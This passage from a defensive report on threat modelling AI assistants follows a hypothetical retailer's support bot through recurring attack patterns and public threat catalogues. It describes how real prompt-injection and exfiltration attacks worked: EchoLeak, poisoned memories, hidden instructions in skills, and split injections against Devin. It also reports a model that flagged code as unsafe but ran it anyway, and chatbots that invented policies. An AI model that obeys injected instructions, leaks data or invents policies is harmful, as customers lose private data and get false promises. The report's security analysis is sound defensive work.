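Under the 2026 guidance, teams start by identifying assets, including abstract ones such as users' trust and the integrity of the agent's actions. They also decide which actions the system should never take, whatever the benefit. The retailer might decide that its assistant must never send money to a new account, show one customer's order to another or change a delivery address. The system prompt can't enforce these limits because the model may not follow it. The retailer can enforce them by leaving the address-changing function out of the toolset and building the other two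 limits into the code for refunds and order lookups.

How much of the system a team controls is a good guide to where it should start.

| Arrangement | Starting point | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The team trains the model | Marshall and colleagues' questions, then a list of assets | It can inspect the data and retrain |
| The team operates someone else's model | Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues' method, with MAESTRO as a check on the infrastructure | It controls the file and the machines but has to make assumptions about the training |
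| The team rents a model | A data flow diagram with STRIDE, the NCC Group rule and Microsoft's "never do" limits | Nearly everything it can change is outside the model |

These are starting points, and the retailer can combine them. It should also write down its assumptions, as the Intel researchers do. For example, until the supplier says how long it keeps messages, the retailer could assume that the supplier keeps them indefinitely.

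### Twenty failures a month

With any of these methods, a team will probably find more threats than it can deal with at once. Teams commonly rank threats by multiplying the impact of each by its likelihood, but Microsoft argues against this for AI systems that operate at a very large scale.

If a system handles N messages and each has a probability p of failing in a particular way, the expected number of failures is pN. The retailer handles 2 million messages a month, so a failure that affects one message in 100,000 would happen about 20 times a month. A one-in-a-million failure would happen twice a month on average. If such failures were independent, the chance of at least one in a given month would be about 86%.

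Microsoft gives the example of a behaviour that occurs once in a million interactions but thousands of times a day, which implies billions of interactions daily. The retailer handles far fewer, but a rate of one in 100,000 interactions would still be a misleading reason to ignore a serious failure.

The probability is also hard to measure. To be 95% confident that a failure affects fewer than one message in 100,000, the team would need about 300,000 representative test messages with no failures. Attacks are even less predictable, because someone who finds wording that works will send it again.

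Microsoft recommends prioritizing threats by impact, however rare they are, and using likelihood to choose the kind of response. People can handle rare severe threats case by case, but frequent ones need automatic controls. Every threat needs an explicit plan, even if it is unlikely.

Ranking by impact prevents a team from dismissing a disaster because of a small and probably unreliable number. But it doesn't help a team choose among several equally severe risks when it has time to address only one this week. Multiplication also isn't entirely to blame for the false comfort, because a team that multiplies the impact by pN, instead of by p alone, will see the 20 failures.

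Suppose the retailer has identified three severe risks. The supplier could leak months of stored messages, which would be the worst outcome but is probably the least likely. The assistant could reveal one customer's order to another, perhaps 20 times a month. It could also pay false refunds of up to €100 each, with no limit on the total. A ranking by impact alone would put the leak first, but the retailer can do little about it quickly except send less data and press the supplier for answers. Restricting the order lookup to the sender's own orders might take a day and would remove most of the second risk.

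The team should therefore use impact to decide which risks it can't drop. It should then compare those risks by how much expected harm a day's work on each would prevent, using rough ranges for likelihood. If it can't estimate the likelihood at all, it can often still limit the damage. For example, if the retailer capped automatic refunds at €5,000 a month, it would know the most it could lose through them each month, whatever p turned out to be.

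With a week, the retailer would probably restrict the order lookup first, then move the refund conditions into code and add the cap. It can email the supplier about stored messages on the first day, since the email takes ten minutes and the answer may take weeks.

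## Which abuses of AI systems recur?

The retailer found its three severe risks by studying its own diagram, but it could have found them sooner by knowing what had already gone wrong in other companies' assistants. A threat pattern describes an abuse that recurs across systems and the conditions that make it possible. Eight patterns follow, each applied to the support assistant as recorded in the inventory, before any fixes.

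The evidence for these abuses varies. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) distinguishes between laboratory demonstrations, weaknesses in real products and confirmed incidents. Many of the best-known cases are weaknesses that researchers found in real products and suppliers fixed, with no public sign that anyone had exploited them.

### Hidden instructions that send data out

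Simon Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls the conditions for this pattern the "lethal trifecta". The system has access to private data, reads text from an attacker, and can send data out.

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, met all three conditions. Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files and chats. An outsider couldn't query it but could send an employee an email. If the employee later asked Copilot a question and it retrieved that email, instructions in the email made the model put confidential details into the web address of an image. The employee's software then fetched the image automatically, sending the details to the attacker. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains that the attack got past a classifier for injected instructions, a filter for outside links, and a rule limiting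 which sites could supply images.

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), a report from the flaw's discoverers at Aim Security, says the attack could have leaked anything in the model's context, including the chat history and any files Copilot had fetched. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity agency's database, rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. The discoverers told Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May and published an advisory in June, saying it had no evidence of attacks on customers.

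Ravia calls the underlying design flaw an "LLM scope violation": text from an untrusted source directs the model to trusted data without the user's consent. Blocking one way for data to leave doesn't remove this flaw. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier attack in which a phishing email made Copilot search the user's inbox and hide the results in a link. Microsoft fixed that vulnerability in July 2024. By June 2025, Willison had seen similar attacks on a dozen products.

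Reports of flaws that expose ChatGPT users' data have continued. *ChatGPT Flaw Could Let Attackers Steal Gmail Data Across User Accounts* (Divya, 2026) reports that planted instructions could move a victim's Gmail data to another ChatGPT account while the visible answer looked normal. *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes another way to extract data, through a preview feature. OpenAI has patched both flaws.

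An attacker could extract data more easily from the support assistant than from Copilot, because the assistant replies to whoever wrote in. They could email it instructions to look up another customer's order, and its reply would contain the details. A filter would have no odd link or image to catch.

### A model with more rights than its user

This pattern arises when an assistant has an account with more permissions than its users have, and no other code checks each user's permissions.

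In 2026, attackers used Instagram's AI-assisted recovery tool to get into other people's accounts. Users who were locked out could ask the tool to email them a password reset link. The system should have rejected any address that didn't belong to the account, but a bug in separate code caused it to send the link anyway. According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, the tool itself "functioned as intended". The attackers didn't need to inject any hidden instructions, so a filter for injections would not have caught the attack.

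The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected. The breach began on 17 April, and Meta discovered it on 31 May. The total may be somewhat too high, because Meta describes its figure for Nebraska as an upper bound that could include legitimate resets.

According to the press report *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (Tangermann, 2026), attackers had Meta's support chatbot change an account's email address and could then pass two-factor authentication. Meta maintains that the attackers could log in only to accounts without two-factor authentication.

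The design flaw is that the system treats the assistant's permission to act as though it were the requester's. Beede's *Confused Deputies in Slack* reports the same flaw from a month-long test of two assistants that a company's staff used in the messaging service Slack. Both acted through service accounts with excessive privileges instead of using the requester's permissions.

At the retailer, the order lookup can read every customer's orders, so the assistant has to identify who is writing. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) describes support agents that relied on the sender's address. The attacker forged the victim's address, and the agents acted on the victim's account. In some cases the attacker also received a copy of the reply. De Ceukelaire earned more than $50,000 in rewards from companies "in just a few weekends" for his research on such weaknesses,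 though the article doesn't give the number of agents he tested.

### Poisoned articles and memories

A system is open to poisoning when it stores text that an outsider can influence and later adds that text to other requests.

One of Ayoub and De Ceukelaire's examples resembles the retailer's situation. A support agent answered questions using pages that a crawler had indexed from the company's own website. The crawler didn't distinguish official policies from forum comments, so it indexed a comment about a nonexistent discount code along with the policies. When a customer asked about discounts, the agent cited the comment, and the citation looked to staff like any other.

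When a system has memory, the model itself may save the poisoned entry. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) analyses six published attacks on real systems, including one against Copilot's memory. The attacker hid instructions in an ordinary-looking document about Albert Einstein. Copilot summarised the document as the user had asked, then asked whether the summary was helpful. Once the user answered, Copilot saved a malicious instruction that influenced later conversations.

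The harm can spread to people who never saw the original text and continue after someone deletes it. The flaw is that the store keeps the words without a usable record of who wrote them.

The support assistant has no memory, and only staff edit its help articles, so its exposure is small. That exposure would grow if the retailer indexed a customer forum or let the assistant write new articles based on resolved complaints. Delivery notes are a minor exception, since they reach the model whenever it looks up the order.

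### Tampered models, skills and connectors

A team is exposed to tampering when it installs a component that outsiders can change and lets that component use the agent's permissions. Matsuoka explains that an attacker can tamper with a model during training, in later fine-tuning or in a compressed copy. An attacker can also alter the packages, skills and tool descriptions around the model. A tampered model may behave normally until it meets a trigger. The trigger can be an ordinary combination of topics, so testing the model in a chat window may not reveal the tampering.

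One case in Chang and colleagues' paper involves a legitimate skill that gave advice on secure programming. The attacker added instructions in characters that are invisible on screen, so a person reviewing the file would have seen only the advice. When a user invoked the skill in Claude, the model also received the hidden instructions, which told it to run a command the attacker had chosen.

The amount of harm depends on the agent's permissions. A tampered model on a machine without network access can't send data anywhere by itself, but one with cloud credentials could delete files and backups at every company that installed it. The design flaw is assuming that every instruction from a trusted source is safe to follow.

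The support assistant uses no skills, and the retailer can't inspect the supplier's model. The assistant's most exposed part is probably the client library that connects to the supplier. The library runs inside the retailer's code, with access to the API key and perhaps the refund function's credentials. A malicious update could steal them without involving the model.

### Model output that another program executes

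Browsers, command shells and databases interpret some of the text they receive as instructions. If one of them receives a model's output without a suitable check, anyone who can influence the output may be able to control that program.

*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* describes how a team at IBM Research attacked two proprietary agent products in 2025. The first helped programmers fix bugs in code stored on GitHub. Anyone allowed to report a bug could hide instructions in the report, although nothing happened until the code's owner tagged the report for the assistant. The assistant could run only commands from an approved list, but some of these could start other programs, which let the testers run their own commands on the hosting platform. There they found copies of code from other projects that used the assistant.

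The second product let users build chatbots and give them tools. It ran users' Python code with hardly any restrictions. When the testers asked for code that would open a connection to an outside machine, the model identified it as potentially unsafe but wrote and ran it anyway. A debugging feature also let users run code without going through the model. The testers found certificates, internal addresses and data left over from earlier sessions.

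Outsiders were therefore able to run commands on the hosting platform in both tests. Two products are too few to estimate how common the problem is. The testers also had the first product's source code, although they thought a determined attacker could have succeeded without it.

The developers' explanations may apply more widely than the result itself. The team behind the GitHub assistant thought an owner who tagged a report had consented to anything the agent did next, even though the owner couldn't see the hidden text. Developers had also relied on cloud monitoring that had worked well for ordinary applications, but it didn't flag the attack because the commands came from a trusted internal service.

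An unsafe output can do harm even if the model has no tools. In another case from Chang and colleagues, a model only printed text about a customer, but the terminal program displaying it interpreted part of the text and sent other customers' data in a network request. EchoLeak also partly fits this pattern. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a record in a public vulnerability database, classes it as unsafe output passed to another component.

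The flaw is that developers treat the model's output as harmless text when the next program interprets it as instructions. If the support assistant sends its replies as formatted emails, an attacker might get a dangerous link into an email sent under the retailer's name. If the order lookup inserts the order number supplied by the model directly into a database command, a customer's email could cause an ordinary SQL injection.

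### Exposed prompts and tool descriptions

Anyone who can talk to an assistant may be able to make it repeat its instructions. This is a problem when the system prompt, tool descriptions or retrieved documents contain something useful to an attacker.

Akdag's *From Recon to Full System Prompt Exfiltration* describes an authorised test of a live support chatbot. An attacker with a browser and no login could obtain the complete system prompt, the internal definitions of its tools and details of the infrastructure. *Pwn the Enterprise* reports that researchers found more than 3,500 agents on the internet that companies had built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio. To attack such an agent, the researchers first got it to reveal its tools and knowledge sources. In one demonstration, they went on to extract the contents of an entire customer database. CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits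 Out Complete Salesforce Records* explains that the agent in that demonstration was a replica of one used by the consulting firm McKinsey, and that the database was a test environment.

Exposure alone may do little damage, but it helps an attacker plan. The GitHub assistant in IBM's test gave detailed feedback even when an injection failed, so attackers could practise on their own projects before choosing a more valuable target. If the exposed material includes credentials, the damage is immediate. SRLabs, a security consultancy, found that a debugging option left on in the web software behind an AI agent had exposed live access tokens. An attacker could have used one of them to read the profiles of everyone in an organisation with millions of employee accounts. This was an ordinary configuration mistake that could be found without attacking the model.

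The design flaw is putting secrets where the model can repeat them, or relying on rules that work only while nobody knows them. The support assistant's system prompt contains the refund policy. If it also includes the rule that claims up to €100 need no approval, a dishonest customer who learned this could claim €95 to avoid review. The limit would still cap the loss on each claim, but the retailer couldn't count on staff seeing the most suspicious ones.

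### Messages that cost more to answer than to send

Sending an email costs almost nothing, while the retailer pays for the text the model reads and writes. A system is vulnerable when outsiders can trigger such costs and nothing limits each sender's use. An attacker might send very long messages, requests that lead to many tool calls, or questions that make the model write long intermediate reasoning before answering.

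Little research covers attacks that make AI systems unavailable. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 papers on prompt injection attacks and found only two about attacks with this aim, both of which targeted the system's reasoning. Abuse can also be much simpler. In *Váš firemní chatbot může pracovat pro hackery*, Brejlová reports from Prague that people can use simple customer chatbots in place of paid AI services, at the company's expense.

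When an AI system accepts work without limiting the resources it uses, the operator may face a large bill or, if the supplier caps usage, customers may get no answer. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) matches this pattern to resource exhaustion, a familiar web application weakness with the same cause.

Suppose the retailer pays one cent for an average message, or €20,000 a month. If an attacker adds a share s of extra messages, each costing k times the average, the bill grows by a factor of 1 + sk. If s = 2.5% and k = 50, the attacker's 50,000 emails would add €25,000 and more than double the bill. The number of incoming messages would rise by only 2.5%, so the retailer would have to monitor spending to notice the attack.

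Abuse doesn't always require an attacker. For example, if the assistant replies to another company's automatic reply, the two systems could keep answering each other until someone stops them.

### Wrong answers without an attacker

Models sometimes produce wrong answers that look right. This is dangerous when an answer leads to an action, or a customer relies on it, before anyone has checked it against a reliable record.

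Tangermann mentions chatbots that invented company policies, which led to confusion and lawsuits, including one against Air Canada. The airline's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip, and in 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate him. Tangermann also cites a report that an in-house agent at Meta caused a critical security incident in March 2026 by exposing sensitive user data to people who weren't authorised to see it.

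Teams may look for a model's mistakes less than for attacks. When Singh and colleagues matched ten common risks of language models to standard categories of software weakness, misinformation was the only one without an equivalent. The flaw is in the surrounding system, which acts on a fluent answer without checking it.

The support assistant might tell a customer that she can return an opened product within 60 days when the policy allows 14. If the refund code applies the real policy, it will reject the refund, but the customer will still have a written promise from the retailer. Checks on the refund function alone would not prevent a loss resulting from that promise.

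### Attacks on trained models

The older attacks that researchers asked practitioners about, such as poisoning and evasion, still matter, but mostly to teams that train or adapt models.

| Attack | How it works | Who needs to care |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Altering an input until the model misclassifies it | Teams that use models to detect fraud, malware or banned content |
| Training-data poisoning | Tampering with the examples a model learns from | Teams that train on public data or users' submissions |
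| Model copying | Training another model to imitate the answers | Companies whose model is itself valuable |
| Inference about training data | Working out from a model's behaviour whether a record was in its training data, or reconstructing part of it | Teams that train on medical, financial or other personal records |

A team that rents a model can still face a related privacy problem. Retrieval systems often find similar passages by converting text into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent its meaning. Singh and colleagues describe how an attacker who intercepts embeddings may be able to reconstruct personal data from them. Stored embeddings therefore need the same protection as the original text.

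The retailer has little reason to spend time on these abuses today, but it should reconsider if it indexes old customer emails for the assistant to search. If it trained a model to spot fraudulent refund claims, evasion would immediately become a concern because dishonest customers could vary their claims until some got through. They could also poison the model if it learned from fraudulent claims that the retailer had accepted as honest.

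### How the patterns combine

Attacks on real products often combine several patterns. Chang and colleagues describe one against an agent connected to GitHub. The attacker posted an ordinary-looking problem report on a public project, and the project's owner asked the agent to deal with it. Instructions in the report made the agent read the owner's private projects and publish information from them in the public one. The attack needed both a hidden instruction and an agent with access beyond the public project.

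Attackers can also split the instructions between sources. In an attack on Devin, a coding agent, one web page made the agent start a local web server that exposed its files and then visit a second page, which made it open the server to the internet. A filter that examined each page separately could have missed the danger. Tests don't cover every combination of attack properties either. Chang and colleagues found that 13% of the possible pairs were missing from all nine prompt injection benchmarks they examined.

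Combined abuses are also harder to recover from. Matsuoka imagines an instruction that lies dormant in a shared skill or memory until an email activates it in many agents at once. Deleting the email would leave the stored instruction in place, and replacing the model wouldn't remove a malicious skill. If the agents could also alter backups, restoring the system might bring the instruction back.

Matsuoka also models how an instruction might spread between two groups of agents. In an example with made-up numbers, each compromised agent passes the instruction to fewer than one other agent in its own group on average, so the instruction would die out in either group alone. But the groups also pass it to each other, and the number of compromised agents grows by a factor of about 1.09 per round. Isolating outside content and limiting what agents store reduces the factor to 0.38, which stops the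 spread. Each part of the larger scenario has some support from experiments or incidents, but Matsuoka found no public case of the whole sequence up to August 2026.

The retailer's most likely combination is much simpler. An outsider gets the assistant to describe its tools and learns that the order lookup accepts any order number. The outsider then emails instructions to look up a series of numbers, and the assistant replies with other customers' names and addresses. Together, the two weaknesses would let a stranger copy part of the order database by email, but a reviewer who considered them separately might rate the exposed tool description as trivial and the lookup account as an internal matter.

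## What do the public threat catalogues contain, and do they match what goes wrong?

Several organisations publish catalogues of threats to AI systems, and an engineer can use them to check a list such as the eight patterns for gaps. The catalogues cover many of the same attacks but divide them differently. Some list risks to an application, and others list attackers' methods or software mistakes. OWASP's list for language model applications is the only one whose publisher has compared its ranking with a large set of recorded incidents.

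### What counts as an entry

Each entry in OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications describes a broad risk, with attack scenarios and mitigations, as Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* explains. The August 2026 edition ranks them in this order:

1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency
4. Supply chain
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption
7. Misinformation
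8. Hidden context exposure
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses
10. Improper output handling

The OWASP list mixes methods of attack (prompt injection), results (sensitive information disclosure) and design flaws (excessive agency), so one attack can involve all three. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026) describes a diagram in the list's new edition that sorts the risks into entry points, amplifiers and impacts. Excessive agency is one of the amplifiers, which turn a small failure into a serious one. Eric also found that the mitigations for six of the ten entries rely on the same few measures, mainly least privilege, permission checks outside the model and checks on data before another program uses it.

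OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, dated 9 December 2025, includes goal hijacking, tool misuse, privilege abuse, memory poisoning and rogue agents, according to CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*. OWASP released it with several companion resources, including FinBot, a practice application that engineers can attack safely.

MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, maintains two of the other catalogues. One of them, ATLAS, lists what attackers do to AI systems and is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. In ATLAS, a tactic is the attacker's goal at one stage, such as reconnaissance, and a technique is a way of achieving it. Testers can use the techniques to plan attacks, and investigators can use them to describe attacks. Thoughtworks (2026), a software consultancy, suggests using ATLAS in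 threat modelling because teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook risks or treat the exercise as a formality.

MITRE's other catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), lists types of software mistake. Most have nothing to do with AI, but two recent entries do. CWE-1427 covers prompts built so that the model can't distinguish outside input from the developer's instructions, and CWE-1426 covers failure to validate a model's output. Developers can use a CWE number to label a bug and look up the usual fixes.

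NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning defines classes of attack and arranges them by type of machine learning, stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It is most useful to people who write standards or need to settle what a term means. A new draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning: A Taxonomy and Terminology of Attacks and Mitigations* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2026), is open for comment until 18 December. In its announcement, NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on agents and has a separate index of attacks on them.

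### One threat in five catalogues

Suppose a customer emails instructions that make the support assistant look up someone else's order and reply with that person's name and address. Here is one plausible way to map the threat.

| Catalogue | Matching entries | Use to the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP, LLM applications | Prompt injection (LLM01), sensitive information disclosure (LLM02), excessive agency (LLM03) | Explaining the threat to a manager |
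| OWASP, agentic applications | Agent goal hijack (ASI01), tool misuse (ASI02), identity and privilege abuse (ASI03) | Seeing that the assistant has more rights than the person writing to it |
| MITRE ATLAS | Indirect prompt injection, AI agent tool invocation, data from AI agent tools, exfiltration via tool invocation | Testing or logging each step |
| CWE | Prompt construction (CWE-1427), authorisation bypass through a user-controlled key (CWE-639) | Finding the code to fix |
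| NIST taxonomy | Indirect prompt injection that compromises privacy | Defining the attack in a policy or contract |

CWE-639, an entry older than language models, would help a developer most. It describes a program that lets people reach others' data by changing an identifier, such as an order number. The order lookup has this flaw, and the fix is to check that the order belongs to the sender.

The match with ATLAS is less exact. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) added the technique "exfiltration via tool invocation" in September, but here the retailer's own code sends the reply, so the model doesn't call a tool to get the data out. Another engineer might reasonably choose a more general technique for leaked data. The choice hardly matters in a design review, but it would affect counts of how often each technique occurs.

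### How OWASP ranked the 2026 list

Earlier editions of the LLM list relied entirely on practitioners' judgement. Steve Wilson told the security company ReversingLabs that, for the 2026 edition, the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. The project then built classifiers to sort the records into categories. Of these records, 6,639 had enough detail to classify, and the other 14% were left out.

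The practitioners' vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incident data for one quarter. The project's leaders wanted to keep the list a consensus and worried that one noisy year of data could override the judgement of hundreds of people. They thought a quarter was enough to move an entry when the vote and the incident data differed widely.

The practitioner vote and the incident record differed most on misinformation, which ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the incidents. It rose from ninth to seventh on the list. Prompt injection stayed first, as practitioners had voted, although incidents alone would have left it out of the top ten. Excessive agency rose from sixth to third, the largest rise that both the vote and the incidents clearly supported.

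If OWASP had applied the published weights to plain ranks, prompt injection would not have come first. It was first in the vote and eleventh at best in the incidents, so its weighted rank would be at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Sensitive information disclosure, for which Invicti reports full agreement, would have a weighted rank of about 2. OWASP may have combined scores instead, with prompt injection far enough ahead in the vote to make up for its low rank in the incidents. Either way, the final order doesn't show how far ahead prompt injection finished.

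Some of the people interpreting the list also sell security products. In an article on the new ranking for The Next Web, Constantin (2026) notes that Wilson, who co-led the project, is an executive at the security company Exabeam. The incidents still support the rise of excessive agency, but this commercial interest is a reason to want to see the classified records themselves.

Larry Maccherone, founder of the technology company Lumenize, objects to the ranking of excessive agency for a different reason. He told ReversingLabs that a system needs considerable agency to find and repair its own faults, so restricting that agency could make the system less secure. His argument may apply to an agent that maintains software, but it doesn't justify letting the retailer's support assistant read every customer's orders.

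### Why are there so few recorded injections?

OWASP attributes the low number of injection incidents to a "defense effect". Teams work hard to stop injection, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. This is possible, but the incident count can't establish it. The number of recorded injections, R, depends on five things:

R = A × s × d × p × c

A is the number of attempts, s the share that succeed, d the share of those that someone notices, p the share of those that reach one of OWASP's databases, and c the share of those that the classifiers label correctly. This ignores other incidents wrongly labelled as injections. OWASP's explanation is that few attempts succeed (s is low).

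Suppose attackers make 100,000 attempts. If 0.1% succeed and half of those successes are recorded with the correct label, the data contains 50 records. It would also contain 50 if 10% succeeded and only 0.5% of those were recorded correctly, but there would have been 10,000 successful attacks instead of 100.

Defences probably explain part of the shortfall, especially at large suppliers, but the British government's survey suggests that many companies have few. Wilson himself told ReversingLabs that attackers were improving their injection techniques faster than models were learning to detect them. If he is right, defences alone are unlikely to have kept injection out of the top ten.

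Under-reporting is at least as plausible an explanation. If the support assistant sent a stranger another customer's address, the log would show an order lookup and a polite reply, as it does thousands of times a day. The victim might never find out. Even if the retailer noticed, it would have little reason to publish the details.

The choice of databases could explain both disagreements. Vulnerability databases mainly tell customers which products to patch, so a flaw in one retailer's assistant would rarely get an entry. A database of harms is more likely to include a chatbot that gave a customer false information, since the customer can notice the mistake and complain. The databases would then contain few injections and many cases of misinformation, even if the true numbers were quite different. OWASP needs two explanations, strong defences for injection and practitioners' outdated assumptions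 for misinformation.

Classifier error is harder to judge. A classifier that labels an injection by its result may count it as a data leak. This could easily happen, since one public database classes EchoLeak, one of the best-known injection attacks, as unsafe output passed to another component. An error rate of 5% would affect about 330 of the 6,639 records, enough to noticeably change the count in a small category.

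OWASP's round-up of incidents in early 2026 gives a little evidence that the classifiers aren't the reason prompt injection makes up a minority of incidents. For the round-up, people matched eight incidents to both OWASP lists. Claw Times describes one of them, GrafanaGhost, as an indirect prompt injection, and several others were supply-chain attacks or abuses of privileges. Eight selected incidents can't establish a rate, though.

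The simplest explanation is that attackers rarely use injection because they have easier ways to get what they want. Researchers could test each explanation.

| Explanation | Data that would test it |
|---|---|
| Defences stop most attacks | Success rates for the same attacks on live systems with strong and weak defences |
| Attackers rarely try | Attempts against decoy assistants that appear to have valuable tools |
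| Nobody notices | The share of planted test attacks that monitoring teams find |
| Companies don't publish | Confidential reports to insurers or regulators, compared with public records |
| The databases favour other harms | Separate rankings for the vulnerability databases and the harm database |
| The classifiers mislabel injections | A random sample labelled by hand, with the method of attack and the result in separate fields |

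OWASP could do the last two checks with the records it already has. If injection ranked low in every source and the hand labels matched the classifiers, the low ranking could still be due to under-reporting, strong defences or lack of interest from attackers. Telling these apart would require decoys and planted attacks, which take more work.

For the retailer, limiting the order lookup to the sender's own orders is worthwhile whatever explains the low count, because it is quick and also prevents accidental leaks. Whether to pay for a filter for injected instructions depends more on the explanation. If the count is low because of filters, going without one would be risky, but if attackers rarely try, a filter may bring little benefit.

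The misinformation result needs similar care. Advait Patel, who created an OWASP security tool, told ReversingLabs that the vote reflects what worries practitioners, while the incidents reflect what has caused harm. His description of the incidents is only partly true, because a vulnerability database also contains flaws that nobody has exploited. A count also gives a trivial wrong answer the same weight as a serious one. Still, the retailer's assistant answers customers' questions all day, so it would be worth spending an afternoon comparing a sample of its replies with the real returns policy.

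### Grades of evidence in ATLAS

ATLAS doesn't rank techniques by frequency, but since September 2025 it has graded the evidence for each one. MITRE uses three grades:

- Feasible: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated: it has worked in a security test or demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- Realized: an attacker has used it in a real incident.

EchoLeak alone would support only the middle grade, because Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a filter that an engineer with one afternoon could use to start with the realized techniques. But a single incident is enough for the top grade, so a realized technique isn't necessarily common. Attacks are also under-reported, and a successful attack that nobody noticed can't raise a technique's grade.

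ATLAS has grown quickly. Version 5.0.0, from September 2025, had 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 33 case studies. By February 2026, version 5.4.0 had 16 tactics, 84 techniques, 56 sub-techniques, 32 mitigations and 42 case studies, according to *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), an unofficial summary.

The figures in between are confusing. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives 16 tactics and 84 techniques for version 5.1.0, from November 2025. Another unofficial summary, *MITRE Corporation*, reports at least 18 new techniques in January and more in February, yet gives the same total of 84. Either MITRE removed or merged about as many techniques as it added, or one of the summaries gives the total for the wrong version.

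The February total is out of date. Cunningham and Dotter report that an ongoing industry collaboration, which finished one phase of its research with the April 2026 release, helped develop or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and over 20 case studies. MITRE has also moved to monthly releases, so a count of ATLAS techniques is of little use without a version number.

A catalogue can grow without attacks becoming more common. Many of the agent techniques added in September 2025 came from work with Zenity, a company that sells security for agents. People from Zenity also helped coordinate the Agent Control Standard, and Zenity's co-founder Michael Bargury praised the new OWASP list in the OWASP GenAI Security Project's announcement. This expertise is useful, but these connections mean that agreement between catalogues isn't always independent confirmation.

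### Techniques that many attacks share

A list of 84 techniques is too long for most design reviews. MITRE's investigation of OpenClaw, the open-source agent with the marketplace of skills, suggests a way to shorten it. The team matched incidents to ATLAS techniques, drew each attack as a sequence of steps, and used the drawings to identify "chokepoint" techniques that attackers relied on (Sundar, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*). The investigation also added seven new techniques to ATLAS, according to *MITRE Corporation*.

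A defender who blocks a chokepoint can stop attacks that start in different places. An attacker who wants another customer's address or a false refund could put instructions to the support assistant in at least three places: an email, a help article or a delivery note. In each case, the attack works only if the model's output triggers a tool call, so a permission check between the output and the tools would cover all three. An email filter would cover only the email. Neither would stop the assistant from inventing a returns policy, because it can do that without a tool.

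The retailer shouldn't simply copy MITRE's chokepoints. OpenClaw runs with its user's broad privileges and can install skills from strangers, whereas the support assistant has two tools and no skills. The investigation also started from known incidents, so it could miss a technique that attackers use without being caught. A team can easily reuse the method, though, by drawing its own three or four worst attacks on one diagram and looking for the step they share.

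### The cost of keeping up

Only two entries in OWASP's LLM list kept their numbers in the 2026 edition. LLM03 meant supply chain in 2025 and now means excessive agency, so an old ticket labelled "LLM03" without a year points to the wrong risk. The new edition was also hard to find at first, because OWASP's main page for the list still presented the 2025 edition as the latest when Eric checked on 5 and 12 August.

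OWASP has tried to make mappings easier to maintain. According to Invicti, the 2026 edition replaces the links in each entry with one appendix that maps the ten risks to specific versions of nine other frameworks. Three of these are from OWASP, three from MITRE, two from NIST and one from the Cloud Security Alliance. The GenAI Security Project offers a separate crosswalk to security and compliance frameworks.

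Mappings tied to fixed versions stay accurate for those versions, but they can go out of date when new ones appear. MITRE released version 20 of ATT&CK on 13 October, about ten weeks after the OWASP list, with new techniques related to AI (*Updates*, 2026). These include prompt injection and data theft through AI agents, according to *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026). Prompt injection is now in both of MITRE's attack catalogues, but OWASP's August appendix was published too early to include the new ATT&CK entries.

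Names change too. In September 2025, MITRE renamed "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool Invocation". NIST's new draft refers to "SI" systems, short for "Super Intelligence", so a search for "AI" could miss relevant passages.

For a small team, this upkeep can take more time than it saves. If the retailer mapped its eight patterns to ATLAS and reviewed each one for ten minutes after every monthly release, the work would take 16 hours a year for that catalogue alone. MITRE's *ATLAS Data* provides the catalogue in machine-readable form with a changelog, so a script could flag entries that MITRE has renamed or withdrawn. A person would still have to decide whether a new technique fits a pattern better.

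The retailer can avoid most of this work by recording one OWASP risk and its year for each pattern, and a CWE number for each flaw in its code. It can add an ATLAS technique when it plans a test, and look up other frameworks only if a customer or auditor asks for them.

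## Which ordinary security practices carry over to models?

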